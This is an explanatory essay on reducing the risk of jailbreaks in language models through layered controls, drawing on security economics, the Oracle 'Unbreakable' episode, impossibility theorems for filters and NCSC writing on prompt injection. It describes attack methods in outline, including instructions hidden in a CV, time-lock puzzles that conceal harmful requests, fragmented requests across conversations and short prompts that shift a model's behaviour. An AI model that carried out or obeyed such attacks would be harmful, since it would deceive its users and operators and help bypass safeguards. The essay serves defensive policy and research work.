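# Managing jailbreak risk with layered controls

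## How cybersecurity treats security as the reduction of risk

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a biological weapon, and add other measures that make misuse less likely, less harmful or easier to detect. All of these measures are called safeguards, or controls. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the model should have refused.

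A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests in a domain such as biology or computer hacking. The difference matters because a serious misuser seldom has just one question. Someone working through a long technical project needs answers at every stage, and if they had only narrow jailbreaks, they would have to find a new one each time the model refused.

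Prompt injection is related to jailbreaking but has a different victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions turn the model against its own user or operator. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user may only have asked for a summary of their email. The term "jailbreak" is used loosely. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an introduction to the subject from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also applies it to the hijacking of a model that can send emails and open company records. Distinguishing the two problems helps because they call for different remedies. Limiting which files the model can open does a lot against injection but very little against a user who only wants information.

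No developer can show that a model is free of jailbreaks. Users can phrase a request in more ways than anyone can test, and training gives a model only an approximate boundary between what to answer and what to refuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore recommends the approach of security engineers, who assume that vulnerabilities will always exist and try to make attacks harder, more expensive and riskier. This approach is much older than language models and has a fair amount of theory behind it.

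### Risk and expected loss

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards and guidance for the federal government. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines risk as a measure of how much a possible event threatens someone, typically a function of the harm the event would do and the likelihood that it happens. The simplest such function multiplies the harm by the likelihood.

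If a company would lose $2 million from a break-in to its customer records, and the chance of a break-in in any one year is 10%, its expected loss is $200,000 a year. In most years it loses nothing and in a bad year it loses $2 million, but $200,000 is the average over many years, which the company can compare with the yearly price of protection.

Now a supplier offers a control for $50,000 a year that halves the chance of a breach to 5%. The expected loss falls to $100,000, so the company saves $100,000 for an outlay of $50,000 and should buy. A second supplier offers to remove the remaining 5% altogether, for a further $150,000 a year. That also saves $100,000, and this time the saving is smaller than the price. A company that buys both controls is perfectly secure, and on average $50,000 a year worse off than if it had stopped at the first. (If the expensive control could do the whole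 job alone, it would cover its cost, $150,000 against $200,000. What counts is how much risk remains when a control arrives.)

The $100,000 a year that the sensible company leaves in place is its residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the chosen safeguards are working. Someone has to accept that risk, preferably as a deliberate decision. NIST wants organisations to hold leaders and managers at every level accountable for managing risk, and it says risk assessments should inform decisions such as whether to authorise a system to operate.

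The hard part of this calculation is estimating the inputs, such as the 10% chance of a breach. If the chance is really 20%, the first control still leaves an expected loss of $200,000, and the second control is worth its $150,000 price. That conclusion holds for any chance above 15%, and most guesses of this sort could easily be off by five percentage points. NIST warns that risk assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement, and it allows organisations to use rough categories instead of numbers. It does ask them to write down their reasons for each value so that another assessor can repeat the exercise.

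Unlike the hail that a home insurer covers, attackers look for weak targets and respond to safeguards. An adversary who sees a safeguard may wait, pick a different target, put more resources into the attack or change the method, which NIST calls threat shifting. A control that halves the chance of a breach this year may therefore do less next year, when attackers have adapted to it. Partly for this reason, NIST treats every assessment as valid only for a limited time and tells organisations to keep repeating it.

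### How much protection is worth buying

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models mathematically when to stop spending on security. It describes a set of information by three numbers: the loss λ that a breach would cause, the probability t of an attack, and the vulnerability v, which is the probability that an attack succeeds if the owner spends nothing more on protection. The expected loss is v × t × λ. If the company above faced a 50% chance of an attack that would succeed one time in five, its expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.5 × $2 million, which is the same $200,000.

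Write L for t × λ, and S(z, v) for the probability that an attack still succeeds after the company has spent z dollars. The net benefit of the spending is then

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers S, the probability of a breach, by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite amount of spending brings S to zero. Under those assumptions, the company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

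How far that goes depends on the shape of S. Suppose each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of a breach, so that S = v × e^(−cz), where c measures how effective the money is. The best amount to spend is then z = ln(cvL)/c. As a share of the expected loss vL, that is ln(x)/x, where x = cvL. This share peaks at 1/e, about 37%, when x equals e. So the company with an expected loss of $200,000 should never spend more than about $74,000, however good the controls are. Spending at that ceiling cuts the chance of a breach to 37% of what it was, which leaves an expected loss of roughly another $74,000. Gordon and Loeb proved the same ceiling for two broad classes of S, and found that in most cases the best amount is well below it.

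They also found that it is not always best to spend the most on protecting the most vulnerable information. In one of their classes, S = v^(αz+1), where α again stands for how effective the money is, spending does the most good at middling levels of vulnerability. Suppose an outlay doubles the exponent from 1 to 2. An attack that would have succeeded 50% of the time now succeeds 25% of the time, a gain of 25 percentage points. At a vulnerability of 99%, the same outlay lowers the figure only to about 98%. At 1%, it removes nearly all the risk, but the gain is less than one percentage point.

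The 37% figure does not hold for every S that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions, although the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007), a page from the two economists' own university, presents it as a general rule. Gordon and Loeb had left the question open, and Willemson answered it in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* by constructing functions that satisfy all the original conditions and justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping the technical requirement that the second derivative be continuous pushes the share towards 100%. In these examples returns diminish much more slowly, so the company has reason to keep spending until the danger has almost gone. Willemson also saw no reason to believe that either of Gordon and Loeb's classes matches any real threat. Gordon and Loeb did prove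 a weaker result for every S meeting their conditions, which is that the best amount to spend is always less than the expected loss.

The model has a more serious limit, which its inventors state: it covers only finite losses that a company can average over. It does not cover national assets or catastrophes, because nobody is indifferent between a small certain loss and a tiny chance of ruin just because the expected losses are equal. The model therefore applies to ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot's help, but not to a chatbot's help with a weapon of mass destruction. Most of the loss from such a weapon would also fall on people other than the developer, which is one reason the economics of company security applies only partly to language models.

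### What controls do to an attacker

Some security controls prevent an attack from succeeding, some detect it, and others limit the damage while it is under way or repair it afterwards. Lampson's 2004 essay *Computer Security in the Real World* sorts defences into five strategies along roughly these lines. The defender can isolate a system and keep everybody out, which is very secure but makes the system useless for most purposes. A firewall excludes only the bad actors. A sandbox, a closed-off area in which a program can run, lets them in but restricts what they can damage. Backups allow recovery, and audits and police make punishment possible. Lampson points out that recovery does nothing for secrecy, because a thief who has read a deleted file still knows its contents after the owner restores it.

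Lampson, then at Microsoft, wanted to explain why nearly every computer in service was so easy to attack after thirty years of research, much of it successful. His answer was mostly about cost. Banks can protect valuables from determined thieves with steel, concrete, time locks and multiple keys, but the resulting safe-deposit boxes are expensive and inconvenient, so people use them only for things they seldom need and could not easily replace. They keep everything else in houses that a burglar could enter with little trouble. This works tolerably well because burglars weigh what they might gain against the severity of the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Locks deter casual intruders, and the police provide most of the remaining deterrence.

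Lampson's police lower the number of attacks, an effect that Gordon and Loeb leave out. The company in their model can lower the chance that an attack succeeds but has to take the number of attacks as given.

Lampson thought that secure systems are complicated and therefore imperfect, and that security gets in the way of other things people want. He thought people overlook both facts when they expect perfection from software because it costs little to copy, never wears out, and can't be drilled open. He mentioned a large company where more than half of the database servers had a blank administrator password. He also noticed that people complain the same day when a system gives them too little access to do their work, but nobody notices excess access until an audit or an attack.

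The idea of measuring a defence by the effort needed to get past it dates back to at least 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in a list of design principles that security courses still teach. They called this effort the work factor and compared it with the resources of a potential attacker. A four-letter password has 26^4, or 456,976, possibilities. That may be enough against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second can try them all in less than half a second. Because the same defence can be adequate against one attacker and worthless against another, security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what skill and money, and for what purpose.

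Makers of safes also sell their product as a way to reduce risk. A safe is rated by how many minutes it can withstand an expert with tools, and the buyer arranges for a guard or the police to arrive before that time runs out.

Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts about applying the idea to computers. Anyone can calculate how much work it takes to try every password, but in most break-ins the attacker looks for a mistake in the program, and nobody can say in advance how long finding one will take. They had similar doubts about what they called compromise recording, where reliable evidence of a break-in compensates for a breakable defence. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief has to wreck the cabinet to get the papers out, so the owner knows they were taken. On a computer, a clever intruder may erase the traces. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*,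 which reviews the 1975 list for modern readers, reports that most analysts have since accepted both ideas.

The best-known item on the list is least privilege, the rule that each user and each program gets only the access needed for its task. An airline's booking clerk needs to make and cancel reservations but not to print a flight's passenger list, so the system should not let the clerk print it. The rule limits what an intruder gets and shortens the list of suspects afterwards, but it does not make a break-in less likely. Cryptosmith gives the everyday example of Unix and Windows commands that grant administrator rights for a single task and then withdraw them.

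### Defence in depth

Saltzer and Schroeder also favoured locks that need two keys, like those on bank deposit boxes, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open them. Defence in depth applies the same idea to whole systems. The term comes from the military, where a defender holds several lines, one behind another, so that an attacker who breaks the first has lost strength and gained little. The US National Security Agency brought it into computing, where it means using several different safeguards so that one can fail without all of them failing. Each safeguard that an attacker must get past or escape is a layer. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a stolen password, which is not enough if the system also checks which device the person is using, whether it is on the company's network and what clearance the employee has.

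Multiple safeguards provide depth when an attacker has to beat all of them in turn. Lampson considered a popular proposal of the time, that organisations should run a mixture of different computer systems so that one flaw could not bring all of them down. He granted that this would frustrate vandals. But if all those systems hold the same critical data, a thief needs a flaw in only one of them, so the variety gives the thief more ways in. NIST recommends studying vulnerabilities in combination, as a sequence of steps that ends in harm, because an attacker can reach some weaknesses only after exploiting others.

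It also helps if the layers do different jobs. A filter that blocks bad requests, a reviewer who reads the logs the next day and a team that repairs what the reviewer finds are unlikely to have the same weakness, whereas one trick may well get through two similar filters. The combined protection from several layers depends heavily on whether they share weaknesses. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has adopted a scheme of this sort. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists its parts: automatic screening of requests and answers, later review by people and by other models, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, monitoring of forums where people trade them, and teams that respond quickly to new ones. The group thinks such layers make an attack much harder and more expensive, but adds that they do not raise the attacker's risk of punishment, which in Lampson's view contributes most to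 security.

### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

Companies sometimes promise more than reduced risk. In November 2001 the database company Oracle launched an advertising campaign for Oracle9i with the words "Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." Its chief executive, Larry Ellison, spoke about the campaign at the Comdex trade show. He called the boast "a very dangerous thing to say", according to a news report forwarded by the mailing list Information Security News. He defended the boast by saying that Oracle's website was getting more than 1,000 attacks a day and had suffered no interruption.

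Even at face value, that record proved little. In December David Litchfield, a British security researcher, revealed that Oracle's application server had a buffer overflow, a common programming error in which overlong input spills into parts of memory where it can change what the program does. The flaw could have let an outsider in over the internet. The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002) reported that Litchfield had found at least seven more flaws that Oracle was still repairing. One of the more serious had been in every version of the database since at least Oracle 8, an earlier release, so it was already there when Ellison spoke. Litchfield knew of nobody who had used any of these holes. But a system that has survived every attack so far may have survived only the attacks that people have thought of.

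Litchfield published his findings in February 2002, along with a paper. Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Flaws Found in Oracle DB, App Server* (2002) reported that the paper began by contradicting Ellison by name: "Oracle9i is breakable." In March CERT/CC (2002), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of software flaws, issued an advisory listing 19 vulnerabilities in Oracle's products. Some took no ingenuity to exploit, because the standard installation came with well-known default passwords and one web page for administrators required no password.

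Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, had a plausible defence of the slogan. Salkever (2002) interviewed her that January for *Backing Up Oracle's "Unbreakable" Vow*. She said the slogan was about "product assurance", and that nobody at Oracle wanted to be in the group that made the company break its word. Every product team, without exception, had to complete a checklist before shipping that covered buffer overflows and default passwords. Two months later, CERT/CC's advisory listed six buffer overflows as well as the default passwords, though some of that software may have shipped before the checklists were fully in use. Davidson also told critics that the database had passed fourteen independent security evaluations. Litchfield was satisfied with her explanation, but Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, objected that the word "unbreakable" has a meaning in English.

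The Register judged the flaws in Oracle's software no more numerous or severe than those in other major products, and Litchfield thought the company repaired them quickly. But the claim that nobody could break in was a problem, because a customer who believes it has little reason to pay for monitoring or to limit what an intruder could reach. David Dittrich, a security engineer at the University of Washington, warned at the time of a false sense of security. iTnews' *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise* reports Davidson's figures from 2003, in which port scans of Oracle's network (probes for a way in) rose from 2,000 a week to 30,000 after the slogan launched. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, the advertising had raised t, the chance of an attack, and done nothing directly about v. By 2003 Davidson conceded that absolute security was not possible.

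In *July 2026 Critical Patch Update Released* (2026), Oracle announced 1,449 security patches for 334 products, its largest security release to date, and urged customers to move to a monthly patching cycle. Oracle attributed the size of the release partly to wider product coverage and partly to AI that helps it find flaws.

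## What changes when the protected system is a language model

The buffer overflows in Oracle's products were mistakes by anyone's standard. No customer wants such a flaw, so an engineer who finds one recognises it and can tell when it is fixed. What counts as a flaw in a language model is less clear, which makes it harder to show that the model is completely secure.

Language models are hard to protect partly because the range of possible inputs is so wide. Researchers who attacked older machine-learning systems, such as image classifiers, usually assumed that the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, for example by 8 steps on a scale of 255. They could sometimes prove that no change within that limit would fool the classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see no comparable limit for jailbreaks, because a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the attacker typed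 to get it. They add that even the problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

"Harmful" also has no exact definition. Early researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained certain stock phrases. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge the reply. Rando and colleagues call this circular, because harm then means whatever the judging model flags. People without the relevant training can't settle the matter either, because they can't tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would produce a working bomb.

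Some answers are also dual use, so even a perfect description of an answer would not be enough to decide whether the model should have given it. For example, an explanation of how a computer worm spreads helps both the administrator who has to stop it and the person who wants to write a new one.

### What the theorems prove

Several groups have tried to turn these difficulties into proofs. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a filter could enforce a rule about what a model's answers mean. Under Rice's theorem (1953), which they used, no algorithm can tell for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs or none behave that way. Language models write programs, so no filter can correctly sort everything a model might write into malicious and harmless.

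*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for any text, whether it breaks the rule. A ban on a list of phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do damage when run does not. Every filter for a rule that fails it makes infinitely many mistakes, so a filter that never lets forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted texts.

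Infinitely many mistakes may matter less than it sounds, because they could all be on texts that nobody will ever ask for. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem puts no minimum on the average error rate. Real answers also have a limited length, so they could in principle be sorted one by one, although a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^500 possible texts of 100 words. Glukhov and colleagues likewise concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but they cite virus detection as evidence that judging programs is hard in practice too.

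Glukhov and colleagues therefore offer another result, for answers of limited length. If a model can disguise its answers on request, and only the user knows how to remove the disguise, then any innocent-looking answer might be a forbidden one. A filter that sees only answers must then allow every answer or block every answer. The result assumes that the model follows complicated instructions without error and that the filter can't read the request. They also describe users who collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. They admit that the user must know how the pieces fit together, and such a user may learn little that is new. They conclude that developers should stop expecting better machine learning to solve the problem and should adopt the tools of computer security, such as access control and user monitoring.

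Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model's own training instead of a filter around it. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. Safety training makes α small. A prompt changes the weights, because the model adapts to the text in front of it, and a number β measures how strongly each sentence can tilt the balance. Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt will bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad component's, and that it needs to be no longer than

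(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences. The logarithm is bad news for the developer. Training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only ln(1000)/β, or about 6.9/β, to the length. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for models in Meta's Llama family, so the extra protection is worth somewhere between a third of a sentence and a sentence and a half.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using a second copy that they had trained to be disagreeable as a stand-in for the bad component. About three sentences were enough to turn the chat model disagreeable, and a protective system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) delayed the change by about one more sentence. Disagreeableness is very different from weapons advice, and the copy only approximated the bad component, since nobody can extract the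 components of a real model. The theorem also depends on the two components being sufficiently distinct, and it covers a model with no other controls around it. The required prompt gets longer as training improves, so they note that a cap on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines how much computing filters need. A filter on requests has to use less computing than the model, since otherwise the developer could use the filter's own model to answer the questions. The proof exploits this gap with a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but slow to solve. Solving the best-known version means squaring a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Whoever made n by multiplying two primes knows a shortcut,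 but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help. If a harmful request is locked inside such a puzzle, a model with enough computing can unlock it, but the filter cannot tell the prompt apart from an innocent one.

The proof needs a model specially built to look for these puzzles and obey what it finds inside, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw people had considered a theoretical edge case. They also prove a result about filters on answers that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but that proof relies on a specially constructed standard of harm as well as a specially constructed model. Neither result covers a filter that can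 read the model's internal workings, and Ball and colleagues take this as a reason to build judgment into the model rather than add it outside.

These theorems all rule out guarantees. They don't establish how often a real filter fails or how much work an attacker must do to make it fail, which a security engineer would want to know anyway.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Attackers have broken published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes progress in combining safety-trained models with filters on requests and answers, but adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate and that protection against the worst attacks has improved slowly.

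*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which makes authorised attempts to break systems to find their weaknesses. The paper calls it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety. It recommends that developers make successful attacks harder, ideally so that they take far more effort than they are worth to the attacker. At the time, jailbreaking most models took very little effort. Attackers seldom used sophisticated mathematical methods because simple prompts written by hand worked as well or better.

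The main tool Bullwinkel and colleagues propose is the break-fix cycle, in which testers attack a model, developers repair what the testers find, and the testers attack again. Microsoft used it on its Phi-3 models. Regulation can also discourage attacks, by requiring good practice from every company and by punishing attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that prompt injection will follow the same course as the buffer overflows of the early 2000s. Those flaws still exist, but layered defences and safer programming have largely contained them.

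Anthropic has described its aim similarly. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* quotes Mrinank Sharma, then head of the company's safeguards research team, who said that no system is perfect and that what matters is how much effort a jailbreak takes, since enough effort "deters a lot of people". That is a good standard for fraud, where the attacker will give up when the work stops being profitable. It is weaker against someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and has no break-even point. The defender then has to hope that the attacker runs out of skill, time or money before succeeding. Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes is a separate problem.

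Prompt injection shows most clearly how language models differ from ordinary software. In December 2025 David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned about it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part of a query is data, so the database never runs that part. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and David C writes that they are now rare.

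That fix can't be applied to a language model, because the model receives its instructions and the document it is working on as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. If a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, the recruiter's model may follow it. Developers can train the model to give less weight to such text or mark the document as data, but these measures only make the attack less likely to work. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", an old term for a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority.

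His advice assumes the confusion is permanent. Developers should use ordinary code to limit what the system can do after an attacker has fooled the model, and keep logs that would reveal the attempt. Buyers should beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

Amer and colleagues give some theoretical support for relying on ordinary code. A monitor that sees every action a program takes, and can stop each one, can perfectly enforce a ban on a named set of actions without working out the program's purpose. But such a monitor, like limits on file access, helps much less with jailbreaks.

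### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that models often cannot recognise misuse even when nobody jailbreaks them. Their main example was phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious page or attachment. The email itself may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are behind a link. The malicious part is the page, which the model never sees, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

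They recommended putting most defences where an attack reaches its target, such as email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses. They also thought it much easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives. Traditional safety engineers would find this focus on the point of use familiar. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that these engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on the safety of large language models is typically not limited to any specific application.

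Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. The two sides are not very far apart, since Narayanan and Kapoor did not say that training models to refuse is useless. Much depends on how many legitimate users a refusal would hurt. Refusing all requests to write emails would be absurd, but refusing detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous would inconvenience a small number of biologists, whom a developer could perhaps serve in another way.

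One of their supporting arguments is weaker now than when they made it. In 2024 they played down the danger of biological advice from models, arguing that the information was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 under a threshold that, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, indicates that a model may significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. Their argument about context has held up better, because many of the questions in a weapons project are ordinary questions about biology, and a model that sees only one of them has little evidence of its purpose.

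### Repairing a jailbreak

Ordinary security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. A programmer who corrects a buffer overflow, for example, usually knows why it happened and can check that the fix works. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this much less true of harmful answers from a model. The same prompt can produce different replies on different attempts, so testers may not know how likely it is to work again. They have little idea why it worked, so they cannot say which other prompts would work for the same reason. They may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful.

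This means that repairs cover less than they appear to. A developer can block the exact wording of a reported jailbreak, but users can rephrase it endlessly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes the point formally for programs, where no finite blacklist catches every dangerous one because there are infinitely many. Retraining the model on reported attacks may also cover some variations, but Rando and colleagues note that no existing defence, including retraining, lets anyone calculate how secure the resulting system is.

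Fixes are much easier to deliver for a hosted language model than for software that customers install. Oracle's 1,449 patches of July 2026 protect only the customers who install them, whereas a hosted model runs on the developer's own machines, so one update protects all its users at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that the main problem is that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

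The advantage disappears with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies, and an update reaches only the people who choose to install it. Users may not need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

### Who bears the loss

Gordon and Loeb's model includes only the company's own losses, which works well enough for a business protecting its own records. But when someone misuses a language model, most of the victims are people outside the company, many of whom have never used the language model.

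Suppose criminals have a 10% chance in any year of using a chatbot for a large fraud, which would cost the victims $20 million and the developer $1 million in legal fees and lost business. A safeguard that halves that chance costs $200,000 a year but saves the developer an expected $50,000, so a developer that considers only its own accounts will not buy it. Including the victims' losses, the expected saving is $1.05 million, about five times the price. The 37% ceiling allows at most about $37,000 a year for security when applied to the developer's own expected loss, and about $770,000 when applied to everyone's.

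Other pressures close part of this gap. A developer may fear for its reputation, or its staff may care about the victims. Governments can also intervene, as the United States did in June 2026 when its reaction to one jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes tax credits for companies that invest in AI security, which would lower the $200,000 in the example instead of raising the developer's $50,000. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers had a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse, since they profit from the good uses, but saw no legal tool to make them do so.

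If email providers and social networks have to catch what models help criminals produce, those businesses and their users pay for the defences. Putting defences outside the model may be the most effective policy, but it shifts the expense away from the company that created the need for them.

### When averages mislead

A filter's low error rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that it will stop a determined attacker. If a filter stops 99.9% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But attackers repeat what works, and someone with a universal jailbreak may get through nearly every time, whatever the filter's average error rate.

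Averages are even less help with catastrophes, which Gordon and Loeb excluded from their model. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a model's help leading to a million deaths at one in 10,000, and another puts it at one in a million, the expected tolls are 100 deaths a year and one death a year, which would justify very different spending. A developer can correct a bad estimate of ordinary fraud within months as cases come in, but will not have enough evidence to settle this disagreement in time. Even at the higher estimate, there is a 99% chance that a century passes without such an event.

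Controls that work after the fact are also less useful against catastrophes. A bank can refund a stolen payment, and a developer can close the account that helped to steal it, but neither remedy has an equivalent after an epidemic, so prevention matters more. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 reflects this. A judgment about what the model might enable was enough to require retraining, filters and restricted access, without anyone first having to show that the expected loss exceeded the cost of those measures.

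### Residual risk as an excuse

A developer could abuse all of this by releasing a poorly protected model, describing whatever went wrong as residual risk, and citing a theorem to show that nobody could have done better. It could also use testing as a similar excuse. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) says that treating red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". A developer also shows little by reporting that it kept harm to other people within a limit it chose itself.

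The impossibility theorems do not excuse a model that gives way to the first clumsy attempt, because they rule out only perfection, and only for certain rules. Amer and colleagues regard using the impossibility to shed responsibility as a moral failure. They want anyone who sets a rule for a model to state which errors the rule tolerates, how often, under what kind of use and against what attacker, and to name who reviews the mistakes. Nobody can verify a promise that a model will never help with a weapon, but people can check a claim that skilled testers, given a month and a stated budget, got no useful help, and they can object that a month was too short.

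The reasoning does not always favour release, either. A manager can refuse to accept the remaining risk, and David C advises doing so when a system cannot tolerate it. Denying that any risk remains would be worse. Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at Cisco, told Communications of the ACM that the biggest danger is organisations assuming that their defences against jailbreaks are 100% effective. The same assumption was the problem with "Unbreakable".

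But a required statement of the remaining risk is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. Rando and colleagues warn that a filter built like the model that judges the test can score almost perfectly and still miss everything the judge misses. Developers also update hosted models without notice, so outsiders may be unable to repeat a test. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that developers have good reason to look for dangerous answers they can train away, but much less reason to look for misuse they cannot prevent. Finding such misuse would force them to admit that they are knowingly releasing a model that people can use to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted third parties to lead that testing.

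## Instructions and refusal training

The model's own behaviour is the least expensive safeguard. Before release, the developer trains the model to refuse some requests and to give some people's instructions priority over others'. Companies that build services on the model add their own instructions. The training and instructions both work through the same text prediction that produces the rest of the model's output, so the developer can make a refusal very likely, but no separate mechanism enforces it.

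### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only to predict text from books and the internet has no habit of refusing requests. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes the two further rounds of training that developers usually use to add this habit. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts its parameters until it writes similar refusals itself. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request. The developer uses their choices to train a second model to score answers, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

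The model also has to learn what not to refuse. If the examples are too cautious, it turns down harmless requests, and if they are too permissive, it gives way too easily. One way to set the balance is to train the model to minimise

L_task + λ × L_safety

where the first term measures how badly the model does its ordinary work, the second measures how badly it handles dangerous requests, and λ sets how much the second counts. A higher λ stops more bomb-makers but will probably also turn away more chemistry students.

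Some newer models also learn to reason about safety rules before they answer. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) think this is partly why some recent models resist jailbreaks much better than older ones. They ran 13 published attacks against ten models and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden help. The average was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), 17% for its o1-mini (2024) and 23% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

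A later release date does not guarantee better refusals. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, averaged 62%, slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The strongest attacks also succeed more often than the averages suggest, and the best one worked 80% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training may not account for all of the improvement, since Xu and colleagues list unspecified "guardrails" among the protections of both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

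Wong and colleagues, a student group at the National University of Singapore, more directly compared a small Llama model that had Meta's safety training to a related model without it. Attacks succeeded 36% of the time against the first and 60% against the second. The experiment was small and the models differed in other ways, but it suggests that refusal training helps a good deal and still lets many attacks through.

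### What a system prompt can enforce

Retraining a model takes expertise and a lot of computing power. An operator, meaning a company that builds a service on someone else's model, can shape the model's behaviour much more easily by writing a system prompt.

Suppose a bank sets up a customer-service assistant. In the system prompt, the bank instructs the model to answer questions about accounts, cards and branches, to be polite, and to give no investment advice. The assistant may refund fees of up to $30 and may discuss an account only with its holder. The bank can write this prompt in an afternoon and change it the next day. Most customers want the kind of help the bank wants to give, so the prompt will usually work. A customer who asks for an answer in Spanish should get one, since nothing in the prompt forbids it. One who asks for help with physics homework should get a polite refusal.

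The rules about refunds and account holders need more than a prompt. If the assistant can call a program that pays out any amount, the $30 limit holds only as long as the model follows it. Even a model that almost always follows the limit will sometimes approve a larger refund if enough customers push for one. If the payment program itself rejects anything above $30, the larger payment won't go through even when a customer persuades the model to attempt it.

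The rule about account holders is weaker still, because the model cannot verify who is typing. The bank's login system identifies the customer, so it should give the model only that customer's records. The assistant then cannot reveal anyone else's balance, even if a user tricks it. The bank should also keep passwords and confidential plans out of the system prompt, since a model can repeat anything in it.

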